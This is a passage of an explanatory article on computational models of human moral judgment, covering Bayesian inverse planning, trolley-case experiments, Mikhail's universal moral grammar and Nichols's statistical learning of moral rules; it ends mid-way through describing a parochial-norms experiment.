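# Computational models of human moral cognition

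## What a computational model of moral judgment explains

A computational model of moral judgment is an explicit procedure, written as rules, equations or an algorithm, for getting from a situation to a verdict such as "permissible", "wrong" or "he is to blame". Psychologists and computer scientists build these models to explain how ordinary people judge, and some hope to use the results in machines. The approach comes from the study of vision. The neuroscientist David Marr treated seeing as a process that turns information about light on the retina into information about objects laid out in space, and he tried to describe that process precisely enough to program. In *Computational ethics*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) propose treating morality the same way.

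### Inputs and outputs

The input to a model of moral judgment is usually a vignette (a story of a few sentences) and sometimes a short animation. Someone must first convert it into a form the model can process, which specifies what each person could have done, what would have followed from each option, and what each person knew and wanted. Researchers often do this by hand, and it is a large part of the work. A model that starts from "Anna harmed Ben" does not explain how people recognise what Anna did as a harm.

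A model's output also needs careful definition, because "moral judgment" covers several different things. Malle (2021), in *Moral Judgments*, separates evaluations (good or bad), norm judgments (permissible, forbidden, required), judgments that an act was morally wrong, and judgments of blame. A permissibility judgment is a norm judgment. It typically concerns an intentional action, often a future one, and is close to all-or-nothing. English speakers talk about "how bad" something is far more readily than "how permissible" it is. Blame attaches to a person for something already done, and it comes in degrees that depend on the person's causal role, intention and knowledge. People may agree that an act is forbidden and still excuse someone who had a good reason for it. "Responsibility" is even more ambiguous, since, as Malle points out, it can mean causing something, having a duty, being capable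 of moral decisions or deserving blame. The models of responsibility judgment concern the narrower, graded question of how far a good or bad outcome is due to a particular person.

Asking people what they themselves would do is a different task from asking them for a moral judgment, and Malle reports that it yields different patterns of answers. According to the handbook chapter *Computational Approaches to Morality* (2023), most computational work concerns moral decisions rather than judgments, partly because judging someone else draws on many other abilities, such as causal reasoning and inferring what others think.

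Awad, Levine and colleagues stress that formal models predict more precisely than verbal theories. A verbal theory might imply that people will say "permissible" more often in one case than in another, but not how much more often, or what will happen in a third case. Cushman (2023), in *Computational Social Psychology*, puts more weight on clarity than on exact numbers, which he thinks psychologists rarely take seriously. Two readers of a verbal theory can mean different things by "harm" or "intuitive" and argue past each other for years. An equation makes the meaning of each term explicit. It also lets researchers combine models, so that a model of how people infer goals can supply the input to a model of blame.

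### Marr's three levels

Marr distinguished three levels of explanation for a system that processes information. The computational level concerns the problem the system solves and what an ideal solution would be. The algorithmic level concerns the steps the system actually takes, and the implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry out those steps.

When a man shoves a woman to the ground, onlookers will probably judge at once that this is bad, but they may change their minds when they realize why he did it. At the computational level, their problem is to infer his goal (to hurt her, or to get her out of the way of a speeding bicycle) from his movement and the surroundings. An ideal solution combines how well each goal would explain the shove with how common such goals are. At the algorithmic level, an onlooker might imagine two or three possible goals and compare them, or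 might rely on a shortcut such as "people who shove are attacking". The implementation level explains how neurons carry out these steps. Two people can solve the same problem by different steps, and either set of steps could in principle run on a chip instead of in a brain.

Many models of social and moral thinking, including most Bayesian ones, are at the computational level. Cushman acknowledges that carrying out the ideal solution exactly would often take more time and computation than anyone has. Some researchers therefore build resource-rational models, which treat the time and computation that thinking requires as part of the problem.

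"Ideal" in Marr's sense does not mean morally ideal. An onlooker who correctly infers that the man meant to hurt the woman has solved a problem of inference, but the question of what is right remains open. This is the difference between descriptive ethics, which studies how people judge, and normative ethics, which studies how they should. Awad, Levine and colleagues give an example in which the two conflict. A German commission set up in 2016 to write principles for self-driving cars prohibited using victims' ages to decide whom to save, but surveys found that the public was typically willing to spare the young over the old. A model that reproduces this preference is a good descriptive model, but its accuracy is no argument against the commission. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026) warn in *Bounded Morality* that if human judgment is partly a product of limited time, information and computing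 power, a machine that faithfully copies it risks inheriting those limits.

### Three families of mechanism, and the trolley cases

Suppose a man takes his neighbour's ladder without asking, to get a child down from a roof. On a rule-based account, an onlooker classifies the act as taking someone's property without permission and judges it wrong unless an exception applies. On an outcome-based account, the onlooker weighs the benefit to the child against the harm to the neighbour. On an agreement-based account, the onlooker considers whether the neighbour would have agreed if there had been time to ask. Moral grammar and learned rules are rule-based models, welfare weighing is outcome-based, and virtual bargaining is agreement-based; universalization draws on all three approaches. Levine, Chater and colleagues, in *Resource-rational contractualism*, try to combine the three kinds of mechanism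 in a single "triple theory". Most psychologists would also include emotion as a candidate mechanism, but few formal models describe it.

Much of the evidence that distinguishes these families comes from three stories in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people on the track ahead.

- In the side-track case, a bystander can throw a switch that diverts the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person.
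- In the footbridge case, there is no side track. The bystander is on a footbridge next to a large man and can stop the trolley only by pushing him into its path, which will kill him.
- In the loop case, there is a switch and one person on the side track, but the side track curves back to the five. The trolley would still reach them if it did not hit the one person, whose body stops it.

All three cases involve sacrificing one person to save five, but people accept the sacrifice most readily in the side-track case, less readily in the loop case, and least readily in the footbridge case. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) collected answers from 70,000 people and found the same order in every country, although the share who accepted each sacrifice varied a good deal. They take the shared order as a sign of basic cognitive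 processes rather than cultural norms. Their participants were visitors to a website about the ethics of self-driving cars, not a random sample, but it would be odd for a selection effect to produce the same order in all 42 countries. A model that only counts deaths cannot explain this order, because it gives the same answer in all three cases.

### From a difference in value to a probability

Many models calculate a number, such as how much better things go if the person acts than if she refrains. Participants mostly answer "acceptable" or "unacceptable". The usual link between the two is the logistic function, also known in this setting as the softmax. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, use it for all of the value-based models they compare. In a general form it is

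$$P(\text{acceptable}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\tau D - b)}}$$

where $D$ is the value of acting minus the value of refraining, $\tau$ is how strongly that difference sways the verdict, and $b$ is a lean towards "unacceptable" that is there even when $D$ is zero. If $D$ and $b$ are both zero, the probability is one half.

If each life counts as one unit in the side-track case, then $D = 5 - 1 = 4$. With $\tau = 0.5$ and no lean, the probability of "acceptable" is $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or 0.88. That is too high for at least one experiment, reported by Malle, in which 65% of participants called switching permissible. Adding a lean of $b = 1.38$ lowers the prediction to 0.65, but so does keeping the lean at zero and lowering $\tau$ to 0.155. In the first version, people care a lot about numbers but are reluctant to interfere. In the second, they are not reluctant at all, but are fairly insensitive to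 numbers. This one result fits both versions, but they make different predictions when the stakes change. With ten people on the main track instead of five, the first predicts 96% and the second 80%. The review *How Formal Models Can Illuminate Mechanisms of Moral Judgment and Decision Making* describes roughly this benefit when it credits formal models with revealing hidden components of moral decisions.

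The formula does not specify what its probability describes. A value of 0.65 could mean that 65 people in 100 always say yes, or that each person would say yes on 65 occasions in 100, and these are very different claims about the mind.

### Inferring a goal from an action

The other widely shared tool handles the problem the onlookers faced with the shove. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, start from a model of planning: a person with a given goal tends to choose actions that reach it at low cost. They then run the model backwards with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence:

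$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{actions, environment}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \text{goal, environment}) \times P(\text{goal} \mid \text{environment})$$

The first term on the right is the likelihood, which is how probable these actions would be if the person had that goal. The second is the prior, which is how probable the goal was before anyone acted. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so we multiply the two terms for every candidate goal and then scale the results so that they add up to one.

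In an invented case, a car has hit a cyclist, and a man runs out of a nearby yard. His goal may be to help or to move his own car. He can leave the yard round a wall or through a gate.

| His goal | Time round the wall | Time through the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the cyclist | 10 seconds | 11 seconds |
| Reach his car | 12 seconds | 9 seconds |

The planner allows for people sometimes taking the slower route. It calculates the probability of each route by applying a softmax to the difference in travel time, with a parameter β for how consistently people pick the quicker one. With β = 1 per second, a man heading for the cyclist goes round the wall with probability $1/(1+e^{-1}) = 0.73$, and a man heading for his car does so with probability $1/(1+e^{3}) = 0.05$. If both goals were equally likely beforehand and the man goes round the wall, the probability that he was going to help is 0.73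 / (0.73 + 0.05), or about 0.94.

The onlooker's prior and assumptions about how people choose also affect the result. An onlooker who has a low opinion of passers-by and gives helping a prior of only one in five ends up at 0.79. An onlooker who thinks people in a panic choose routes almost at random (β = 0.3) ends up at about two thirds, because a detour is then weak evidence of anything. So two people can watch the same man, reason equally well and disagree about how much credit he deserves. Cushman regards this kind of inference as indispensable to models of moral judgment, because moral judgment depends so much on intentions, beliefs and motives, which nobody can observe directly.

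### How researchers test a model

The experiments by Baker and colleagues illustrate most of the standard steps in testing a model. Sixteen participants watched animations of a dot moving through a simple maze with three marked goals, and were told that the dot was an alien heading for one of the goals. The animation paused at certain points, and participants rated how likely each goal was. The researchers averaged the ratings and correlated them with each model's predictions, using cross-validation to avoid rewarding a model merely for being flexible. (A correlation of 1 means that predictions and ratings fall on a straight line, and 0 means no linear relation.) In a second experiment, another sixteen people saw a longer path first and then judged what the alien had been aiming for at an earlier point.

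| Model | Judging as the path unfolds | Judging an earlier point afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Goal can occasionally change | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Fixed goal with possible subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Last movement only | 0.96 | 0.91 |

Two of the rival models are versions of the best model with a component removed. Setting the chance of changing goals to zero gives the fixed-goal model. When that chance is at its maximum, earlier moves no longer matter, and the model reduces to a crude heuristic that the alien is probably going wherever it last moved towards. Comparing the best model with these versions shows whether the component is needed.

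In the first experiment, a rule that ignores everything except the last movement correlates with participants' judgments at 0.96, almost as well as full inverse planning at 0.97. The difference is statistically significant but too small to be strong evidence about how the mind works. The correlations are close because all four models made similar predictions on most trials. The small set of trials on which the models differed is much better evidence for inverse planning than its overall correlation. In these trials, the alien had gone around a wall that had a gap in it, and its latest steps fitted goals A and B equally well. Participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B, since an alien heading for B would have used the gap, while the last-movement rule rated the two about equal.

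Correlation also ignores scale, so a model whose predictions were all exactly half of people's ratings would still have a correlation of 1. Researchers therefore often add measures such as the Akaike information criterion, which favors models that make the observed answers probable and penalizes them for each adjustable parameter.

None of these measures gets round the problem of averaging. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues had each participant judge one story about fishing six times, changing a single number in it. On average, acceptability fell as the number rose, with the steepest drop about where their model put it. But 55% of participants answered "acceptable" every time and 18% answered "unacceptable" every time. Only 27% changed their answer at all, and it was their answers that gave the average its shape. Someone who saw only the average might conclude that people in general grow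 stricter as the number rises, when nearly three quarters of them did not budge. (Half of the original 700 participants are not in these figures, because they failed questions checking that they had understood and accepted the story. Exclusion on that scale is a cost of using elaborate vignettes.)

Even a model that fits one person's answers well may not reveal the steps that person takes to reach them. Cushman describes research in which people guessed how much someone liked an option from how long that person took to choose it. The guesses matched a Bayesian calculation based on a detailed model of choice, but he thinks it quite unlikely that anyone performed that calculation exactly. The match supports a claim at Marr's computational level, about the problem people are solving, but doesn't establish which algorithm they use to solve it.

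One partial remedy is to model people individually. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) examines judgments about which patient should receive a kidney. Because moral judgments vary so much between people, the researchers ran every comparison on individual participants' data. Their models were at least as accurate as all the alternatives they tested, which included logistic regression, decision trees and neural networks. This approach avoids averaging across people, but it does not settle which procedure a given participant uses. When two procedures predict that participant's judgments equally well, telling them apart requires a pair of patients on which they disagree.

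## Universal moral grammar: unconscious principles behind moral judgments

Moral grammar is the most fully worked-out of the rule-based models. It holds that people judge acts by principles they follow but cannot state, much as English speakers hear that "a red big house" is wrong without knowing any rule about the order of adjectives. The philosopher John Rawls suggested the comparison in section 9 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he likened describing a person's sense of justice to describing a native speaker's sense of what is grammatical. Linguists had found that describing the sense of grammar took theoretical constructions far removed from the rules people can cite, and Rawls expected moral philosophy to need something similar.

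### From Rawls's remark to a research programme

Rawls had in mind the work of the linguist Noam Chomsky. Speakers can understand and judge sentences they have never met before, so Chomsky argued that they must have a finite system of rules that generates such sentences. He called this system their competence and distinguished it from performance, which is what they say and understand on a given occasion, when they may be tired or distracted. He also argued that children hear too little evidence to learn these rules from experience alone, so they must be born with part of the grammar.

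The legal scholar and philosopher John Mikhail did most to turn the analogy into a model. In *Toward a Universal Moral Grammar*, Mikhail, Sorrentino and Spelke (1998) adapted Chomsky's questions to ask what moral knowledge consists of, how people acquire it, and how they use it. The philosopher Susan Dwyer focused on acquisition, especially how small children come to treat moral rules (don't hit) differently from conventional ones (don't wear pyjamas to school). The psychologist Marc Hauser ran large experiments. In *Reviving Rawls's Linguistic Analogy*, Hauser, Young and Cushman (2008) argue that all humans have a moral faculty that produces judgments from the causes and consequences of actions. Hauser also allows for cultural differences. In a short essay for the website Edge, he describes a few abstract rules and a learning mechanism that narrows the possible moral systems to a limited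 set.

In a set of lecture slides, Mikhail (2017) lists computational, unconscious and innate among the properties of moral judgment, and adds "domain-specific Darwinian algorithms". Three of these claims are easy to confuse: that unconscious rules generate moral judgments, that the rules are specific to morality, and that they are innate. Any of them could be true without the others. For example, people unconsciously follow learned rules about how close to stand to a stranger. A tendency to track what others are trying to do could be innate and serve many purposes besides morality. A ban on charging interest is a moral rule that its followers learned and can recite.

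### From a story to a verdict

Mikhail's procedure starts from a story such as the side-track case. The story contains no mention of battery, means or side effects, so the listener has to supply them. On Mikhail's account this takes several conversions:

1. **Temporal structure.** The listener picks out the events and puts them in order. "She killed him by pushing him" mentions the death first, although the push came first.
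2. **Causal structure.** The listener breaks up verbs such as "kill" into "cause to die" and links each event to whatever it brought about.
3. **Moral structure.** The listener labels the effects. Death and injury are bad, and preventing them is good.
4. **Intentional structure.** Without evidence to the contrary, the listener assumes that the agent is aiming at the good effect. Anything on the causal path to that effect is a means, and anything else the agent foresees is a side effect.

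The listener then looks for forbidden acts in the result. Battery is, roughly, harmful contact with someone who has not consented to it, and homicide is causing a person's death. Identifying battery takes another inference, because the story doesn't say whether the man on the track would consent to being hit. Listeners assume that he wouldn't.

Mikhail represents the outcome as an act tree, an idea he took from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. For example, a person may throw a switch by moving her hand, and turn a trolley by throwing the switch. In the tree, each of these acts is done by doing the one below it. The trunk runs from the bodily movement through the means to the end, and side effects branch off from it. In *Elements of Moral Cognition* (2011), Mikhail defines two kinds of link in these trees: I-generation, for what the agent does intentionally by doing something else, and K-generation,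 for what she does knowingly.

| | Side-track case | Footbridge case |
|---|---|---|
| Order of events | She throws the switch; the trolley turns away from the five; it hits the one; he dies | She pushes the man; the trolley hits him; he dies and the trolley stops short of the five |
| Good effect | Five people do not die | Five people do not die |
| Bad effects | One man is hit and dies | One man is pushed, is hit and dies |
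| Means to the good effect | Turning the trolley | Pushing the man, and the trolley hitting him |
| Side effects | The hit and the death | The death |

The rules now apply to the tree. Battery and homicide are forbidden, and by what Mikhail calls the principle of natural liberty, whatever is not forbidden is allowed. There is also an exception, the principle of double effect, which goes back to the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas. An otherwise forbidden act that has both good and bad effects may be permissible if it meets four conditions:

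- the agent does not intend the forbidden act itself, either as an end or as a means;
- she intends the good effects and not the bad ones;
- the good effects outweigh the bad ones;
- no morally better alternative is available.

In the side-track case, the bystander commits battery and homicide, since she causes a trolley to strike and kill a man. But the five are safe once the trolley turns, so hitting the man contributes nothing to saving them. Five lives outweigh one, and there is no third option. All four conditions hold, so the verdict is "permissible". In the footbridge case, the bystander needs the trolley to hit the man, so she has to push him into its path. The push and the collision are both batteries committed as a means of saving the five, so the first condition fails and the verdict is "forbidden".

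The woman on the footbridge needs the man's body to stop the trolley, but she doesn't need him to die, so a version of double effect that prohibited only intended killing would permit her action. Mikhail's version prohibits it because the rule covers battery as well as homicide, and the collision is itself a battery.

### How well the verdicts match people's answers

A fair test of these rules requires cases that differ in their act trees and in as little else as possible. The footbridge and side-track cases are a poor pair for this because only the footbridge case involves shoving somebody. The loop case is better because the bystander only throws a switch but still uses the man's body as a means. A companion case puts a heavy object on the loop with the man standing in front of it. The object would stop the trolley anyway, so hitting him is a side effect.

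Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *A dissociation between moral judgments and justifications*, put all four cases to several thousand visitors to a website.

| Case | Harm to the one man | Verdict from Mikhail's rules | Participants answering "permissible" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side track | Side effect | Permissible | 85% |
| Footbridge | Means | Forbidden | 12% |
| Loop | Means | Forbidden | 56% |
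| Loop with heavy object | Side effect | Permissible | 72% |

The two loop cases differ by 16 percentage points, in the direction that double effect predicts. Mikhail had found nearly the same gap in his own smaller experiments, with 48% and 62%. The pattern in the larger study varied little with participants' gender, age, education, ethnicity, religion or nationality, although the sample included only people who found an English-language website about morality.

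But the rules give the same verdict on the loop and footbridge cases, while participants' acceptance rates differed by 44 percentage points. More than half accepted the loop case, where battery is used as a means, so something other than the act tree must have a large effect. Joshua Greene and colleagues (2009) identified one candidate, which they called personal force. Participants thought it as bad to push the man off the footbridge with a pole as to do it by hand, but less bad to drop him through a trapdoor by flipping a switch. Mikhail's rules treat all three as intended battery.

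The effect is also smaller than the rules predict. On a scale from 1 (completely acceptable) to 7 (completely wrong), people rate the side-track case at about 4 and the footbridge case at about 5. When researchers control for physical contact and similar factors, the distinction between means and side effect changes ratings by only about 0.3 points. In one controlled pair of cases, a pilot speeds his boat towards five drowning swimmers, knowing that a passenger will fall off the back and drown. In one version, the fall is an unwanted result of the acceleration. In the other, the passenger's weight is slowing the boat, and the pilot accelerates to make him fall off. People judge the second version only slightly more harshly, whereas the rules predict a switch from "permissible" to "forbidden".

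Random noise would blur a sharp boundary, but it wouldn't explain why people rate the loop case so differently from the footbridge case. This weakens the possible defense that the rules describe competence while the ratings reflect noisy performance. It seems more natural to drop the sharp boundary and treat intended battery as one of several penalties, added to the difference in value before the logistic function converts the total into a probability. This would keep Mikhail's act trees but abandon the idea that the rules alone determine the verdict.

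Emotion has been the main alternative to rules in this debate. Greene's earlier brain-imaging studies found that "personal" dilemmas like the footbridge case increased activity in regions associated with emotional processing, and he concluded that emotion drives the refusal to sacrifice one person for others. In *Any Animal Whatever*, Mikhail noted that 22 of Greene's 25 personal scenarios describe what a lawyer would regard, on the face of it, as purposeful battery or intentional homicide, and two more involve rape or sexual battery. Participants may therefore have recognised a crime first and reacted emotionally afterwards.

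That order is possible, but emotion can also come first. Prinz, in *Is Morality Innate?*, describes an experiment in which people hypnotised to feel a pang of disgust at a neutral word, such as "often", judged characters more harshly when the word appeared in the story. They even condemned some characters whom the control group described favourably. Mahlmann (2023), who defends the nativist view in *The Mentalist Theory of Ethics and Law*, regards such influences as performance problems. He compares them to the effect of loud techno music on people's mathematics, which nobody studies to find out how the mind does mathematics. The comparison only works if moral judgments come from a separate, emotion-free system that disgust can interfere with, which Prinz denies.

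### Principles that people cannot state

The evidence that people cannot explain their own pattern of judgments is stronger. Mikhail, Sorrentino and Spelke ran three experiments with a total of 125 men and women aged 18 to 60. The participants' verdicts largely agreed with each other and with the act trees, but the principles they gave to explain them varied widely. None of them could consistently state the principles that fitted their judgments, and many seemed puzzled that a small change of wording had shifted their intuitions. In the larger web study by Hauser and colleagues, most participants also failed to give a justification that accounted for their answers.

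People can state some of the principles behind their moral judgments. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The role of conscious reasoning and intuition in moral judgment*, compared double effect with two other principles: that harm by action is worse than harm by omission, and that harm involving physical contact is worse than harm without it. The study gave each participant 32 scenarios and examined which principles they used to justify their answers. Participants generally cited action and contact, but not the difference between means and side effects. A quarter of them had studied some moral philosophy, so if anything the group should have been better than most at naming double effect.

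A model can fit people's answers even if they don't unconsciously hold its principle. Fiery Cushman and Liane Young (2011) tested an alternative explanation with a version of the boat story that had no moral content. In it, the pilot is hurrying to photograph seals, and seaweed falls off the back of the boat. People still saw the fall as more intended when it was a means than when it was a side effect. The distinction may therefore come from how people ordinarily work out what others intend, and affect moral judgment only because people condemn intended harm more than unintended harm.

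This result mostly affects the claim that the rules are specific to morality. Mikhail's model borrows its theory of action from Goldman, and its trees can also describe morally neutral acts such as making a sandwich. Only the later steps, which add good and bad effects and prohibitions, have moral content. If the sensitivity to means comes from the general theory of action, a distinctively moral principle of double effect explains less. Nativists have other evidence of specialised reasoning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science* describes experiments in which people made fewer mistakes detecting violations of social rules than of abstract ones, which Leda Cosmides and John Tooby take to show a specialised capacity. But social rules include more than moral ones, and a mechanism for detecting violations wouldn't explain which rules people have.

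### Assuming good intentions

The fourth conversion requires an assumption that is not in the story. The causal structure of the side-track case is the same whether the man at the switch wanted to save the five or had a grudge against the one. Listeners must decide which effect he intended before they can apply double effect, and Mikhail proposed that they presume innocence. In the Bayesian formula for inferring goals, this presumption is a prior that strongly favours the good effect.

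In *Presumed Innocent?* (2018), Levine, Mikhail and Leslie tested the proposal on adults. They told one group that the man wanted to save the five, another that he wanted to kill the one, and a third nothing about his aims.

| What participants were told | He threw the switch to save the five | Permissible |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (60 people) | 98% | 72% |
| He wanted to save the five (54 people) | 98% | 78% |
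| He wanted to kill the one (55 people) | 33% | 49% |

The group that heard nothing about his aims answered almost exactly like the group that heard he meant well. A simpler explanation is that the act itself is evidence of good motives, since someone who enjoys killing would do better to leave the switch alone and let five people die. The researchers therefore reversed the numbers, with one person on the main track and five on the side track. Of the 57 people who heard nothing about his aims, 95% still thought that he wanted to save the one, but only 30% found his action permissible. Double effect also predicts this low figure, because good intentions do not make an act permissible when its bad effects outweigh the good.

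One figure in the table fits double effect less well. If the man intends the death, the second condition fails and the act should be forbidden, yet 49% of those who heard that he wanted to kill (27 people) still called it permissible. A third of the group (18 people) rejected the premise and said that he was trying to save the five. That leaves at least nine who must have believed that he meant to kill and that he was allowed to throw the switch. Perhaps they judged the act separately from the man.

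In the third experiment, preschoolers aged three to six heard about Sally, who puts up a gate that stops a squirrel from eating five children's cookies but sends it to eat another child's. Of the 50 children who were told nothing about Sally's aims, 66% said that she did not make the one child sad on purpose. The figure was 60% among those told that she was protecting the five, but only 14% among those told that she was after the one child's cookie, so the children used information about intentions. Their presumption of innocence looks weaker than the adults', but the question itself was probably hard for them, since even among children told that Sally meant well, only 60% answered "not on purpose."

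Children assume good intentions by about age four, which suggests that this prior may be innate, but they could have learned it by watching people in their first few years. Levine and colleagues leave open whether it is innate or learned from simpler cases where an action has only one notable effect. Their participants mostly came from stable, non-violent homes, where expecting good intentions would usually be right. Children who grew up amid violence would make a better test, since a learned prior should be weaker in them.

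### The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument

The main argument that the principles are innate comes directly from Chomsky. Applied to double effect it goes like this:

1. People, including fairly young children, judge in accordance with the principle.
2. Nobody teaches it to them, and the examples they encounter fit many other principles equally well.
3. A child with only general-purpose learning abilities would have no reason to settle on this principle over the others.
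4. So children must bring something to the task, and the best candidate is innate knowledge specific to morality.

Mikhail and his co-authors pointed out in 1998 that the lack of conscious access supports the second premise, because parents who cannot state a principle cannot explain it to their children. The examples children learn from are also ambiguous. A child who is told off for hitting her brother, but not for knocking him over while running for a ball, might infer any of several rules: that she mustn't hurt people as a means to an end, that she mustn't hurt them on purpose, or that she mustn't hurt them with her hands.

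Prinz, a philosopher who thinks morality is a by-product of other capacities, doubts that any moral rule with specific content is universal, even a ban on harming the innocent. In parts of highland New Guinea, homicide accounted for between 20 and 35 percent of recorded male deaths. Among the Ilongot of the Philippines, a boy became a man by taking the head of an innocent person from the next village, and women cheered when he came home. Prinz argues that saying everyone accepts a rule against harm "unless there is an overriding reason" is empty without a principled list of the reasons, because the claim would still be true with any other verb in place of "harm".

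Mahlmann would answer that behaviour is not moral judgment, and that self-interest and passion distort judgment as well. This answers the objection from the homicide statistics, which only record what people did. It is a weaker answer to the example of the cheering women, who were evaluating the act and evidently approved. The nativist could say that their judgment was also biased, but needs an independent way of telling which judgments are biased. Otherwise, no custom could count against the theory.

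Double effect is a better reply to the charge of emptiness. It lists definite conditions under which harm is permissible, and it rules out some harms that would do more good than bad. But the rules that Mikhail and his co-authors described as a "fragment" of moral grammar don't cover punishment, war or initiation rites, where societies seem to differ most.

Critics have the stronger case against the premise that children get too little evidence to learn moral rules in general. The philosopher Chandra Sripada (2008) points out that children get plenty of explicit moral instruction and correction, and that moral rules are much simpler than those of grammar. Another philosopher, Kim Sterelny (2010), argues that adults organise children's surroundings in ways that make moral learning easier. But parents who say "don't hit" are not teaching double effect, so the premise is more plausible for that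 principle than for a list of forbidden acts. Mahlmann also appeals to findings that children operate with normative principles before they can talk, when nobody can have explained a rule to them. Those findings would count against the view that morality comes entirely from teaching, but an infant could favour fairness or kindness without distinguishing means from side effects.

General-purpose learning might explain how people come to follow the principle of double effect. The philosopher Shaun Nichols and his colleagues argue that ordinary statistical learning can lead a child to a narrow rule when the examples fit it closely. Alternatively, Cushman (2013) suggested that someone who has often seen bad results follow from hurting people may come to avoid any plan that includes hurting someone as a step. Side effects are not steps in the plan, so this habit would apply only to harm used as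 a means, and nobody would have to learn double effect as such.

Even if children bring something innate to learning morality, it need not be knowledge about morality. Prinz gives the example of circus fleas, which have no instinct for ball games but toss a ball to one another because the trainer has coated it with a chemical they instinctively avoid. He thinks that rules against harm may likewise grow out of people's liking for company and their care for their friends, neither of which is a moral principle.

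### Moral grammar without innateness

Mikhail's procedure works the same way whether its rules are innate or learned. A listener who had learned the prohibition on battery, and had learned to expect good intentions, would build the same act trees and reach the same verdicts. One argument for unconscious principles does not rely on any claim about infancy either. Kürthy (2019), in *"Ought Implies Can" as a Principle of the Moral Faculty*, defends the analogy with language partly because moral judgment is productive, meaning that people can judge acts they have never encountered, so they need abstract principles and not just a list of remembered cases.

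The theory loses its reason to expect the same principles in every society. The order of the three trolley cases, which was the same in all 42 countries, would then need another explanation. Prinz's explanation for moral rules that turn up everywhere is that people all over the world face many of the same problems and have the same cognitive resources for solving them. On that view, the shared order could come from shared ways of planning and reading intentions, and principles that depend more on local custom should vary much more.

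## How people could learn moral rules from examples

Parents mostly correct particular acts, such as hitting someone or throwing blocks on the floor, and they rarely explain how far the rule extends. The child still learns a rule that covers acts nobody has mentioned. Shaun Nichols, in *Rational Rules* (2021), treats this as the same kind of statistical inference that lets children work out what "dog" refers to from a few examples. If he is right, children can learn subtle moral distinctions without an innate moral grammar.

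### The size principle

Suppose someone picks either a four-sided or a ten-sided die and rolls 1, 1, 3, 2, 1, 2, 4, 1. Either die could produce this sequence, but Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016) point out in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* that the four-sided die is the much better guess, because eight rolls of the ten-sided die would probably have included a number above 4. Each roll has a probability of 1/4 with the four-sided die and 1/10 with the ten-sided die, so the sequence is $(10/4)^8$, or about 1,500, times as likely with the four-sided die.

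This is the size principle: if several hypotheses fit all the examples, the narrowest one gains the most support, and its advantage multiplies with each new example. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2020), in *When in Rome, do as Bayesians do*, write it as

$$P(\text{examples} \mid \text{rule}) = \left(\frac{1}{\text{size of rule}}\right)^n$$

where the size is the number of possible violations the rule covers and $n$ is the number of examples. Bayes' rule then multiplies this likelihood by the prior, as it does when an onlooker infers a goal.

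A child who is new to a nursery might have to work out its rule about blocks on the floor. The rule could be narrow, "don't put blocks on the floor", which can be broken in 8 ways, such as throwing blocks or tipping out the box. It could also be broad, "don't let blocks be on the floor", which can be broken in 24 ways. These are the same 8 acts and 16 omissions, such as walking past a block that another child dropped. The new child hears the teacher correct three children, all of whom put blocks on the floor themselves. The probability of those three examples is $(1/8)^3$ under the narrow rule and $(1/24)^3$ under the broad one, so they favour the narrow rule by $3^3$, or 27 to 1.

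If the child thought the two rules equally likely beforehand, she should now be 96% sure of the narrow rule. If she thought the broad rule ten times as likely, she should now be 73% sure of the narrow one. But if she saw even one child corrected for walking past a block, she should conclude that the broad rule is right, because the narrow rule doesn't cover that.

The principle comes from outside moral psychology. *Learning multiple rules simultaneously* calls it a frequent assumption in Bayesian models of cognition and describes its use in a model of infants who hear three-syllable strings. In every string, the first two syllables match and the last is "di". The model favours the rule that requires both features because fewer strings satisfy it.

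### Rules against acts

Nichols calls the narrow kind of rule act-based, because it prohibits people from causing an outcome but not from allowing it. A consequence-based rule requires people to minimize the outcome, however it comes about. Most everyday moral rules are act-based. For example, "Don't steal" doesn't require people to prevent thefts by others.

Nichols and colleagues tested whether people learn new rules this way by showing them examples of violations and asking about other cases. In the examples, someone's action caused a certain outcome. According to *Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post about the experiments, participants extended the rule to similar acts with similar outcomes, but not to cases where someone failed to prevent the outcome.

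One example was enough for participants to infer an act-based rule. The size principle alone doesn't explain this well, since a single example in the nursery would favour the narrow rule by only 3 to 1. The participants probably expected an act-based rule from the start. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, consider that this expectation may be innate, but suggest that people learn it as an overhypothesis, a generalisation about what rules are usually like. Someone who has emptied several bags of marbles and found that each held only one colour will guess the colour of the next bag from a single marble. Likewise, someone who has met hundreds of act-based rules needs only one example to guess that a new rule is act-based.

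They tested this by changing which rules people learned first. After learning three consequence-based rules, participants were more likely to interpret a new rule as consequence-based. Laws that also covered accidents shifted their expectations too. A rigid innate bias would be harder to change, but experience could override a weak one. The results therefore show that people can learn this expectation, but not that they start without one.

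Nichols also uses the size principle to explain how children learn the distinction between means and side effects. Intended harms are a subset of foreseen harms, so a child who hears only about intended harms should infer the narrower rule against intended harm. This is a reply to the nativist argument that children get too little evidence to learn double effect. But parents also scold children for careless side effects, such as knocking someone over while running, and each scolding is evidence against the narrower rule. The size principle also does not explain how children learn the other conditions of double effect, that the benefits outweigh the harm and that there is no better alternative.

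### Whom a rule covers

The most detailed published test concerns a different distinction, between rules for one group and rules for everyone. In *Rational learners and parochial norms* (2023), Partington, Nichols and Kushnir showed 480 adults an island with two invented peoples, Hibbles and Glerks. About 35% of each group wore a ribbon. Participants watched a video in which four ribbon-wearers, all from the same group, were each pointed out with the words "This is against the rule." They then judged whether a ribbon-wearer from the other group was also breaking the rule.

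The researchers varied how much of the island's population belonged to the group in the video. If the rule applied to everybody, four Glerks in a row would be a striking coincidence when Glerks are a fifth of the population, but unremarkable when they are four fifths.

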